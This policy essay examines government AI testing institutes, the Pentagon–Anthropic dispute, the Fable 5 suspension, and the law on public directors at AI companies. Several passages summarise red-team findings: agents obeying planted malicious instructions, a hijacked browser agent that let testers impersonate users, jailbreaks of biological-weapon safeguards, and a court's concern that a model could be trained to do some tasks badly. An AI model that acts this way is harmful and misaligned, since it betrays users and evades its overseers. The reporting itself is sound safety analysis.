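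AI research tested that choice on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published four papers of results on lattices by an internal Claude model. The most important result was a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems far faster than earlier methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm does not break the two standards. On December 3, the agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

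NIST's judgement looks sound, and it matches the panel's. The panel expects the attack to improve, so NIST may still prove to have been too confident, but it had prepared for that possibility. Its third standard, for digital signatures, doesn't depend on lattices, and in 2025 the agency chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses different mathematics. Although a company's AI found the attack, NIST had staff who could tell within a week how much it mattered.

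### What CAISSI and the UK institute test

CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of NIST. It tests models for abilities that could endanger national security, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and looks for ways around companies' safeguards. American companies give it access to their models voluntarily. It has also tested Chinese models without their makers' help. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

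Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work on a larger scale. It employs more than 100 technical staff, including former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to public supercomputers. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had tested more than 30 models in two years and had found a way to defeat the safeguards of every system it tried. But the safeguards were getting harder to defeat. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later.

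CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News that calls the centre "tiny". Pay limits don't seem to explain the gap. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and the British institute has recruited well with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is roughly the same. Its bigger budget and steadier political support probably matter more.

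Companies have acted on both institutes' findings. OpenAI described two examples in September 2025. In one, the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The centre's staff then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks the AI model. About half the time, the combined attack let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

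The British institute worked on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around them, which led OpenAI to change its software, its enforcement rules and the training of its automated filters. Both examples come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership as a success and to leave out any findings it ignored. But it had no obvious reason to invent a story in which government testers found a serious vulnerability that its own engineers had dismissed.

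These results are the clearest evidence against the claim that governments cannot understand frontier AI. Small teams of public employees understood parts of the company's product better than the company did. They had to work with the product itself, and a board summary would not have shown them that two minor flaws and a hijacked model together created a serious flaw.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

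The year's longest dispute between the government and an AI company began with a contract for Anthropic's Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

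Anthropic defended its restrictions partly on technical grounds. Dario Amodei wrote to the department that they came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. When they met on February 24, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not describe its models as unsafe or insecure, but he would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military.

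Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Claude as a danger and the second as essential to the country. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

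The written technical case for these measures was a four-page memorandum, which officials finished after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its main argument depended on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude after the department had installed it, but Anthropic has no such access. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, which are contract terms. In court the government backed away from the argument and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

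The department's own specialists had earlier reached a different view. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 they approved Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified work. The disputed restrictions were in force throughout. Until March 2, 2026, the department had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic. It had the relevant knowledge but either didn't ask for it or didn't use it when writing the memorandum.

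On August 27 the California judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary. A second designation rests on a different statute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform some national security work.

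This fear is more credible than the backdoor theory, because a developer can train a new version of a model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule that out. But the same is true of every supplier, and the department could test each new version before installing it. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. It did not decide whether sabotage was likely. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

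In the America First Policy Institute's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing a different supplier. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in May, telling the appeals court that the government can decline to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

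Who should control a weapon is a political question, so the officials could refuse Anthropic's terms without making a technical mistake. Their technical judgement failed when they described the company as a danger. Politics explains this failure better than ignorance does, because the department had already paid for vetting that contradicted their description.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

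On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone.

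A report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the US government's order to suspend access to the model. Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, and later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government's side comes mostly from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two accounts disagree on nearly everything that would show whether the order was justified.

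| Question | Administration officials and Fox Business' other sources | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the workaround open up? | The full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| Who found it? | Amazon and five other companies | Amazon researchers |
| What did the government tell Anthropic? | It raised concerns, which the company brushed off | It gave no details at first, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
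| How did Anthropic respond? | With "recklessness", and too little urgency | It was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused a fix |

Anthropic says it gave the task in Amazon's report to older and weaker models, and that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the workaround. Anthropic chose the tests and had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with access to those models and the report could check it, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

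A competent evaluator would have made this comparison first, because the danger of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates a jailbreak first on this added capability, then on how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

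The government employed people who could have made the comparison. Government testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and CAISSI tested both the original safeguards and the later ones. Anthropic says that CAISSI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISSI has not published its own view. CAISSI and the office that issued the order both belong to the Commerce Department, which suggests that the department either did not consult its own experts or overruled them.

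In the officials' defence, they had to decide quickly. If the workaround had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, each day of delay would have let criminals look for weaknesses in banks and hospitals. A pause of under three weeks was a small disruption compared with that risk. A careful expert who had seen only the first report might also have wanted a pause, though probably with more than 90 minutes' notice.

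The choice of export controls is harder to defend on technical grounds. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so an order based on nationality didn't match the risk. The government probably chose export controls because they let the Commerce Department act overnight, and Congress had passed no law for recalling a dangerous model.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. The government withdrew the order on June 30. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, making the product somewhat worse for users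 to protect against something Anthropic considers nearly harmless.

Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models, computing power for their research, and its own technical staff to work alongside them. This is valuable help for a centre with $10 million a year, but the centre would then depend partly on equipment and advice from a company it is supposed to check.

### CAISSI and the White House

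On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

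The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, so the terms of the arrangement are unclear.

The centre was already unstable. A new director was hired in April and fired within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

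Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The June order somewhat supports the second argument, because a centre with direct access to the White House might have been able to explain within hours how little the Amazon report showed.

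Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's technical judgement has suffered, and this is the strongest reason to worry. When the centre published its DeepSeek comparison, other researchers could examine and challenge its methods. Outside scrutiny also exposed bad ciphers in NIST's open contests, while NIST's worst mistake came when it relied on an agency with secret aims. Engineers who report privately to a political office may still do excellent work, but the public will have little reason to trust a reassuring finding if findings are released only when the White House likes them.

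In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. CAISSI is the obvious body to do this, but it has no permanent director and little money.

### What one director would lack

Governments can understand advanced technology when they employ people to do so and give them access to the relevant systems or data. The State Department's analysts had detailed logs, CAISI's testers could attack ChatGPT Agent itself, and the engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov could see which machines were failing. A public director would join an AI company's board without such access and would depend on management's papers.

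A director appointed from one of these institutes would therefore bring only part of what makes the institutes good. A former CAISI tester would remember how two minor flaws combined into a serious one, and would ask better questions as a result. But the tester would no longer have the colleagues or computing budget needed to test such an attack.

A director has some advantages that the institutes lack. The officials who stopped Fable 5 learned of the problem after its release and had to rely on a legal tool made for another purpose. A director could have asked weeks earlier what Anthropic would do if someone defeated the safeguards in the first few days, and who would answer the government's call. Asking this would not have required a laboratory, but deciding whether Amazon's report described a real danger did, and even a director who had spent years testing models would have had to ask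 someone else to run the comparison.

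## Whom a public director must serve

A public director may interpret the results of a safety test correctly and still vote badly, because the law may require the director to put shareholders first, the appointing body may want something else, and a president may threaten directors who disobey. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules on loyalty apply unless Congress overrides them, as the Sanders bill would.

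### Delaware's ordinary rule

Under Delaware law, every director owes a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a whole, and a director who favours the investor who appointed them breaches it. In April 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, wrote in *Guilbeau v. Footprint* that Delaware law "does not generally recognize constituency directors" (quoted in Jenkins's *Fiduciary Duties*, 2026). Some board members in that case had referred to duties to "stakeholders", and Laster thought they had misunderstood the law. By that reasoning, a public director at an ordinary company could not put workers or the general public ahead of shareholders.

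A month later Laster ruled on a director accused of waiting for instructions. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein describe the case, *Zync v. Porsche*, in *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights*. Zync made video entertainment for cars. Porsche owned 5 percent of it and had put one of its own employees on the three-member board, and Zync could not borrow without that director's approval. One fund offered to lead a $10 million investment and another offered to buy the company for $50 million. According to the complaint, the director would not act on either offer without Porsche's permission, Porsche stalled, and Zync shut down in 2022. Laster let the claims against the director and Porsche go ahead. The director may have breached the duty of loyalty by simply doing what Porsche wanted, and Porsche may be liable for giving the instructions.

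An official on an AI company's board could make the same mistake by refusing to vote until hearing back from a cabinet secretary. Weinstein and colleagues advise that directors may consult the investor but must then decide for the company. They also warn investors about appointing their own employees, who owe loyalty to both the investor and the company. For a government, this favours appointing a university researcher over a civil servant, even if both know the same amount about AI.

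An investor using a contractual veto has more freedom than a director, because it can refuse consent for selfish reasons as long as it isn't merely trying to harm the company. This helps explain why the U.S. Steel golden share was effective. Howard Lutnick could defend the Granite City plant for political reasons, while a director who voted for the same reasons would have risked a lawsuit.

Unlike Porsche, the US government might not have to defend itself in court. Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, studied the stakes that the Treasury acquired in General Motors, the insurer AIG and other companies during the financial crisis. Shareholders can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented, and only in federal court. Directors who are not federal employees have no such immunity. Without a special law, a public director could therefore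 have to answer alone in court for a decision that officials had demanded.

### More room at public benefit corporations

The rule is looser at Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations. Directors of such companies "can and must balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). The firm was describing *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 decision about the student lender MPower Financing. The court held that these directors do not have to maximise shareholder value when they approve a change of control, whereas directors selling control of an ordinary company usually must seek the best price.

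Under Delaware's statute, these directors satisfy their duty in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no personal stake in it, and make a choice that some sensible person would approve. Members of the public cannot sue over the result, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A public director at Anthropic could lawfully speak for call-centre workers, but the other directors could give those workers very little weight with little risk of a lawsuit.

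OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. A public director could therefore put safety ahead of profit in those decisions without a new law, but would need one at Nvidia, Alphabet or Meta, which are ordinary corporations.

### The duty in the Sanders bill

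The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4825, would require every fund representative to advance the fund's five goals, which include worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency. Advancing them would be a proper purpose even if it cost the company money, regardless of state law or the company's charter. The bill expressly overrides the duty to balance interests at a public benefit corporation.

Nobody could sue a representative, or challenge a board's action under the clause, "on the ground that it advanced those goals". This protection is narrower than complete immunity, since a representative who took a bribe or voted without reading the board papers could still face a claim for dishonesty or carelessness.

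The American Action Forum reads the clause as also protecting private directors who vote with the representatives. That is probably right in effect, because a shareholder could not overturn a delay that the whole board had approved for safety reasons. But the bill rewrites only the representatives' duties. On a nine-seat board, four directors might have to pursue the five goals while the other five still owed their ordinary duties to the company and its shareholders. In *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom*, Elson and Goossen (2016) warned of a similar problem, that a government shareholder leaves independent directors caught between the government's aims and shareholder value.

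A bigger weakness is that the bill doesn't rank the goals, so a representative could defend almost any vote. They could justify delaying a model on the grounds of public safety, or releasing it because the revenue keeps the company solvent. The clause also overrides company charters, so it could weaken OpenAI's safety rule, which requires such decisions to be based on the mission alone. A representative could rely on the bill to support a risky release that would protect jobs.

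The bill also doesn't give anyone an express right to sue a representative who neglects the goals. Private shareholders would have little recourse against the fund, which could claim the government's immunity, or against representatives who said they were pursuing one of the five goals. Supporters might reply that public directors should answer to voters rather than to shareholders' lawyers. The commission's independence and openness are then more important, since courts would do little to check it. In a later article of the same name, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that neither legal structures set up in advance nor court review afterwards held much promise against political interference.

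### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose a company has a model ready for release, but there is some evidence from testing that criminals could use it to attack power grids. Three more months of work would remove the danger and cost the company $1 billion in profit. An attack would cost the company $40 billion in compensation and lost business, and everyone else $200 billion.

If the chance of an attack is 5 percent, an immediate release has an expected cost to the company of $2 billion (5 percent of $40 billion). The delay costs $1 billion, so it is worthwhile even if only shareholders' interests count. If the chance is 1 percent, the company's expected cost falls to $400 million, and shareholders do better from an immediate release. But people outside the company would bear an expected cost of $2 billion, twice the cost of the delay.

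Technical knowledge helps a director work out whether the chance is closer to 5 percent or 1 percent, but whose losses the director should count depends on the law.

| Rule | 5 percent chance of an attack | 1 percent chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Delay, which also saves shareholders money | Release, unless the director honestly believes that delay helps the company in some other way |
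| Public benefit corporation | Delay | Either, after weighing profit against the public's risk |
| OpenAI's safety rule | Delay | Whichever serves the mission, ignoring shareholders' profit |
| Sanders bill | Delay, to advance public safety | Delay for public safety, though a representative could defend release as good for solvency |

In practice, a director of the ordinary company could probably vote for delay even at 1 percent, because courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest, and caution can protect a company's reputation. The legal risk comes from saying openly that the vote put public safety ahead of profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, defended an anti-takeover plan as a way to preserve the company's culture of public service. A Delaware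 judge struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit company could not openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. The bill's clearest benefit is that it would let a representative say that public safety was worth the lost profit.

Now suppose the chance is 5 percent but the commission wants an immediate release so the fund can make a large payment to the public that year. Under the ordinary rule, a representative who knew the risk and obeyed would be in much the same position as Porsche's director. Under the bill, that representative would have a defence, because revenue supports solvency. An expert could lawfully refuse, since the bill doesn't require representatives to accept the commission's view of how to advance the goals, but the commission would then decide whether the expert kept the seat.

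### The commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 1914. Trump fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of those faults, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

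On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional because officials who use executive power must be removable by the president at will. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent commissions had relied on.

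Supporters of the bill could argue that the ruling does not cover the fund's commission, because the Court relied on the FTC's powers to make rules, judge cases and bring lawsuits, and the commission would have none of these. The Court also noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A Treasury body that used half of a company's votes to pursue five goals set by Congress would fit that description fairly well.

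The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate ruling that day, the Court upheld its governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history, which goes back to the first two Banks of the United States. The government owned a fifth of the shares in each, an old precedent for a public stake in a private company. But the Court based the exception on those banks' influence over monetary policy, so an AI fund would have trouble claiming it.

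If a court struck out the removal clause, it would probably leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court has done in similar cases. The fund would keep half of the industry, and the president could dismiss any commissioner over a vote. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article from before the ruling, gives a hypothetical example of what could follow. The government owns a large stake in a chemical company, and a whistleblower accuses the company of hiding a cancer risk. The president, who has boasted about the investment and is running for re-election, orders the head of the securities regulator to drop the investigation or be fired. A president could put the same pressure on the commissioners who vote an AI fund's shares.

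Congress could still make such pressure harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. Since no party could hold more than four of the seven seats, a rule requiring five votes would force the larger party to win at least one vote from outside it. A president could respond by firing the members outside that party, but the commission would then be unable to act.

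### Protection for fund representatives

The bill would give fund representatives neither a fixed term nor protection from removal. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time, but the fund and the private shareholders would each have exactly half. Neither side could normally remove a representative alone before the next annual election, when the commission could choose someone else. A president who could dismiss the commissioners could thus get rid of an unwelcome expert within about a year.

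The representatives' legal status is also uncertain. The Constitution's rules on appointments apply to anyone in a continuing position with significant federal authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*. One vote on a private company's board may not count as significant federal authority. If judges ruled that it did, the president, a court or the head of a department would have to appoint the representatives, and a commission inside the Treasury might not count as the head of a department. *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officers whom someone else appointed.

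Representatives could have conflicts of interest with the company too. The bill bars former commissioners, but not former representatives, from working for a covered company for five years. It also doesn't specify whether representatives could keep directors' pay, which at large American companies is often more than $300,000 a year, much of it in shares. A representative who owned those shares would have a personal reason to oppose the three-month delay.

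### What a director may tell the government

The commission could hardly supervise its representatives without knowing what happened in the boardroom. Delaware courts generally let an investor see what its director sees if everyone understood that the director was there to represent the investor, as Judge Travis Laster explained in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). But the director may not share the company's secrets in ways that harm it. Porsche's director at Zync encouraged Zync's founder to show Porsche a confidential draft contract with one of Porsche's competitors, supposedly to help arrange a loan that never came. Laster treated this as a sign of bad faith.

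Giving company information to the government is more awkward than giving it to Porsche because the government also regulates AI companies, buys from them and can prosecute them. If a representative learned that a company's AI agents had broken into a hospital's computers, telling the commission might protect other hospitals, but the commission might tell the Justice Department, which could prosecute the company. The bill has no rule about this. Its only provision on company secrets requires the commission to leave material non-public information out of its published yearly report. California's AI law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but an outside director is not normally an employee.

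If managers think everything a representative hears will reach the government, they may put less in the board papers. They may also hold back legal advice for fear of losing the right to keep it confidential, as the Post Office's lawyers did with the Swift report. An agreement on which officials may see board papers, and which dangers a director must report, would prevent some of these disputes. The commission could still end up with the secrets of every large American AI company in one place, which would be a security risk.

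### When the First Amendment would bind an AI company

The First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech but does not bind private companies. Anthropic can decide which political questions Claude answers, while a federal agency with its own chatbot would have to justify rules that favoured one opinion over another. A company can count as part of the government under the First Amendment if officials have enough control over it.

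The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting one because it was political. The Supreme Court ruled that a corporation is part of the government under the First Amendment when three conditions hold:

- the government created it by a special law
- it exists to further governmental objectives
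- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors

Congress declared in Amtrak's founding statute that the company was not a government agency, but the Court held that such a label could not settle a constitutional question. The Court took the same approach in a second Amtrak case in 2015, looking at "the practical reality of federal control and supervision", according to The United States Law Week (2015).

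The Sanders bill would probably not make OpenAI or Nvidia part of the government. Under *Lebron*, a company does not become part of the government just because the government owns shares in it. Congress did not create either company, and the fund would be guaranteed only four seats on a nine-seat board. The trade group NetChoice nonetheless claims that forcing a government stake on AI labs "compromises the First Amendment".

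El-Sayed's plan comes closer, because it would give the public a permanent majority of the directors. Congress still would not have created the companies. But the Court reasoned in *Lebron* that a government must not escape the Constitution by acting through a corporation, and a future court might apply that reasoning to a corporation the government had taken over.

If a company counted as part of the government, users could challenge its rules about what its models may say. Courts would almost certainly uphold a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, but they might strike down a filter on lawful political insults. The company would probably also lose its own free-speech claims against the government. Anthropic persuaded a judge in August that officials had illegally punished it for its criticism, and a company that was part of the government could hardly make that argument.

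Even when the company remains private, the First Amendment bars officials from coercing it into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). If the commission threatened a company to make its model friendlier to the president, the company could sue, and the bill's liability clause could not override the Constitution. This gives some protection against the ideological control that David Sacks fears, though quiet persuasion inside a boardroom would be much harder to prove.

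### One owner with directors at rival companies

The fund would have representatives at OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans competitors from sharing a director, and antitrust officials apply it even to an investor that sends different people to rival boards as its agents. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal antitrust law did not cover the Postal Service because it was part of the government. The fund could probably make the same argument and appoint different people to each company.

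The American Action Forum overstates the law when it describes common ownership of competitors as generally illegal. Large index funds own shares in most listed companies in an industry, but they do not appoint their own directors to all of them and give those directors the same five goals.

The bill's own ban on coordination may therefore matter more than section 8. It covers any use of the fund's rights that has the effect of coordinating competitors, so the commission could break it unintentionally. For example, if representatives at three companies read the same worrying research and the commission encouraged each of them to vote for a three-month delay, the delays could count as coordination even if the purpose was safety, because AI companies compete partly on release timing. The ban applies to the commission, so representatives who acted without its guidance could argue that their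 votes were their own. But they would have less help from the one body that could compare the risks at all three companies.

Common ownership also complicates a director's loyalty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Meta, a shareholder argued that directors should consider investors' wider portfolios, because most investors own shares in many companies. A Delaware judge rejected this and held that directors owe their duties to the particular company they serve. The fund would also own shares in several companies. If a delay cost OpenAI $1 billion in profit and Anthropic gained the same amount, the fund would lose $500 million on OpenAI and gain $500 million on Anthropic. Its representative could therefore worry less about the delay than OpenAI's other directors, and might be a better judge of safety as a result. But the other directors would have good reason to exclude that representative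 from discussions about winning customers back from Anthropic.

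## How qualified public directors could be chosen and supported

Even if the law allows a fund representative to put safety first, the representative still has to be able to recognise an unsafe model. The Sanders bill leaves the fund's commission to decide who has that ability. Europe's bank supervisors, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Norway's government all have more developed ways of choosing directors.

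| System | Who judges competence | By what criteria | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank's test of bank directors | The bank, then supervisors | Experience, reputation, independence, available time and what the board knows as a whole | Extra conditions, refusal or removal |
| EU law on financial firms' computer systems | The firm and its directors, then supervisors | Enough current knowledge to understand and assess technology risk | Supervisors can order changes and impose penalties |
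| OECD guidelines for state-owned companies | The government that owns the company | Qualifications and independent judgement | No penalty, because the guidelines are not binding |
| Norway's practice at the oil company Equinor | A nomination committee, then an elected assembly | The skills the board needs, capacity and diversity | The company's owners can have the director replaced |

### The European Central Bank's test

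Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has decided who may sit on the boards of the euro area's largest banks. Each bank proposes and vouches for its candidates, and the ECB then makes its own assessment with national supervisors. Under the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), an ordinary non-executive director normally has enough experience after three recent years in senior management in a relevant field, and a chair after ten. Every director also needs basic knowledge of seven subjects, including risk management, accounting and how to read a bank's financial information.

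Candidates who fall short can still pass if they know something the bank needs, such as computing, and agree to training in the rest. The ECB can make approval conditional on a course, which someone already in the job must usually finish within six months. It can also refuse a candidate or remove a sitting director. Banks must immediately report new facts that might change the ECB's assessment, according to its *Fit and proper* (2026).

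The test also covers political conflicts of interest, but it doesn't bar politicians or state representatives. Supervisors consider whether public duties would stop a candidate from acting in the bank's interest.

Few candidates fail the ECB's assessment. In 2025 the ECB received 1,672 cases and had concerns in about two-fifths of its assessments, most often about time, experience or conflicts of interest. It attached conditions or other measures to about 9 percent of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 candidates, fewer than 2 percent of the total, after the ECB signalled that it might refuse them. The test may be lenient, or banks may have learned not to propose people who would fail it.

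Some evidence suggests that the supervisors' doubts are well founded. Faella, Scheins and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the SSM's fitness and propriety work for banks' performance*, studied appointments from 2014 to 2023. Banks did worse after appointing people whom supervisors had raised concerns about, and the effect came from cases serious enough for the ECB to impose measures. This may be because troubled banks attract weaker candidates or closer scrutiny. The ECB also published the study, which is favourable to its own work.

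Vetting is slow, averaging 113 days in 2025, and can be unfair. The Irish Times' *Spotlight on Central Bank's vetting process should lower risk of groupthink* (2024) reported that Ireland's central bank had approved 11,000 people in four years, while about 1,200 withdrew, often because their chances looked slim. People who withdraw don't get an appeal hearing. Very few candidates waited for a formal refusal, but one who was refused appealed, and the tribunal found serious faults in how the central bank had treated them.

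An AI fund should copy the ECB's independence more than its thresholds. The ECB neither owns the banks nor picks the people it assesses, whereas the Sanders commission would both choose its representatives and decide whether they were qualified. Requiring three years in senior management would favour executives over engineers who had spent their careers testing models. That would be a poor choice, because Hau and Thum's study of German banks found no significant benefit from management experience.

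### Computing knowledge on bank boards

European supervisors kept finding bank boards that knew too little about computer systems and security. Since March 2024 the ECB has expected each board to have at least one non-executive director with recent expertise in these subjects, and it considers five years of practical experience enough. The other directors need a sufficient understanding and should take a course at least once a year, according to the ECB's *New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks* (2024). The ECB applies the policy case by case, considering each bank's size and risks. Skadden warned clients in *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024) that the ECB may reject a director if the bank can't show that the person is suitable.

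The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to financial firms since January 2025, gives the board final responsibility for technology risk under Article 5. Its chapter on ICT risk management requires every director to keep up enough knowledge and skill to understand and assess that risk, including through regular training. DORA doesn't require directors to pass an exam or boards to include an expert, so a supervisor may discover only after a system fails that a board has learned very little.

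The two rules work better together, because an expert can spot a warning like the one in the Post Office's Deloitte papers, and trained colleagues are more likely to support the expert in demanding an answer.

### State-owned companies and Norway's seats at Equinor

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which member governments revised in May 2024, is the main international standard for government-owned companies. It recommends that governments choose directors on merit through a transparent process and keep ministers off boards. Civil servants may serve if they meet the same standard and accept the same legal duties as other directors. The Sanders bill has no rule against ministers serving as directors.

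Governments follow the OECD's guidelines for state-owned enterprises voluntarily, and many have tried to make their boards more professional. The OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, a study of more than 30 economies, concluded that these efforts had generally worked but were incomplete. Pay is part of the problem, and *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, from the Belgian directors' institute GUBERNA, notes that the OECD advises paying independent directors competitively and training them throughout their time on the board.

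El-Sayed's AI plan cites Norway's board seats at Equinor as a precedent for public directors. Norway owns 67 percent of Equinor, but no seats belong to the government. Norway's ownership policy keeps ministers off company boards, along with civil servants who deal with the company in question. A nomination committee, which has included a ministry official, proposes candidates, and an assembly elects the board. Shareholders choose two-thirds of the assembly and employees choose the rest.

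With 67 percent of the votes, the state can largely determine who represents shareholders in the assembly. This gives Norway great power over Equinor's board, as El-Sayed says, but he is wrong if he means that government representatives sit on it. The directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, as directors of an ordinary Delaware company do.

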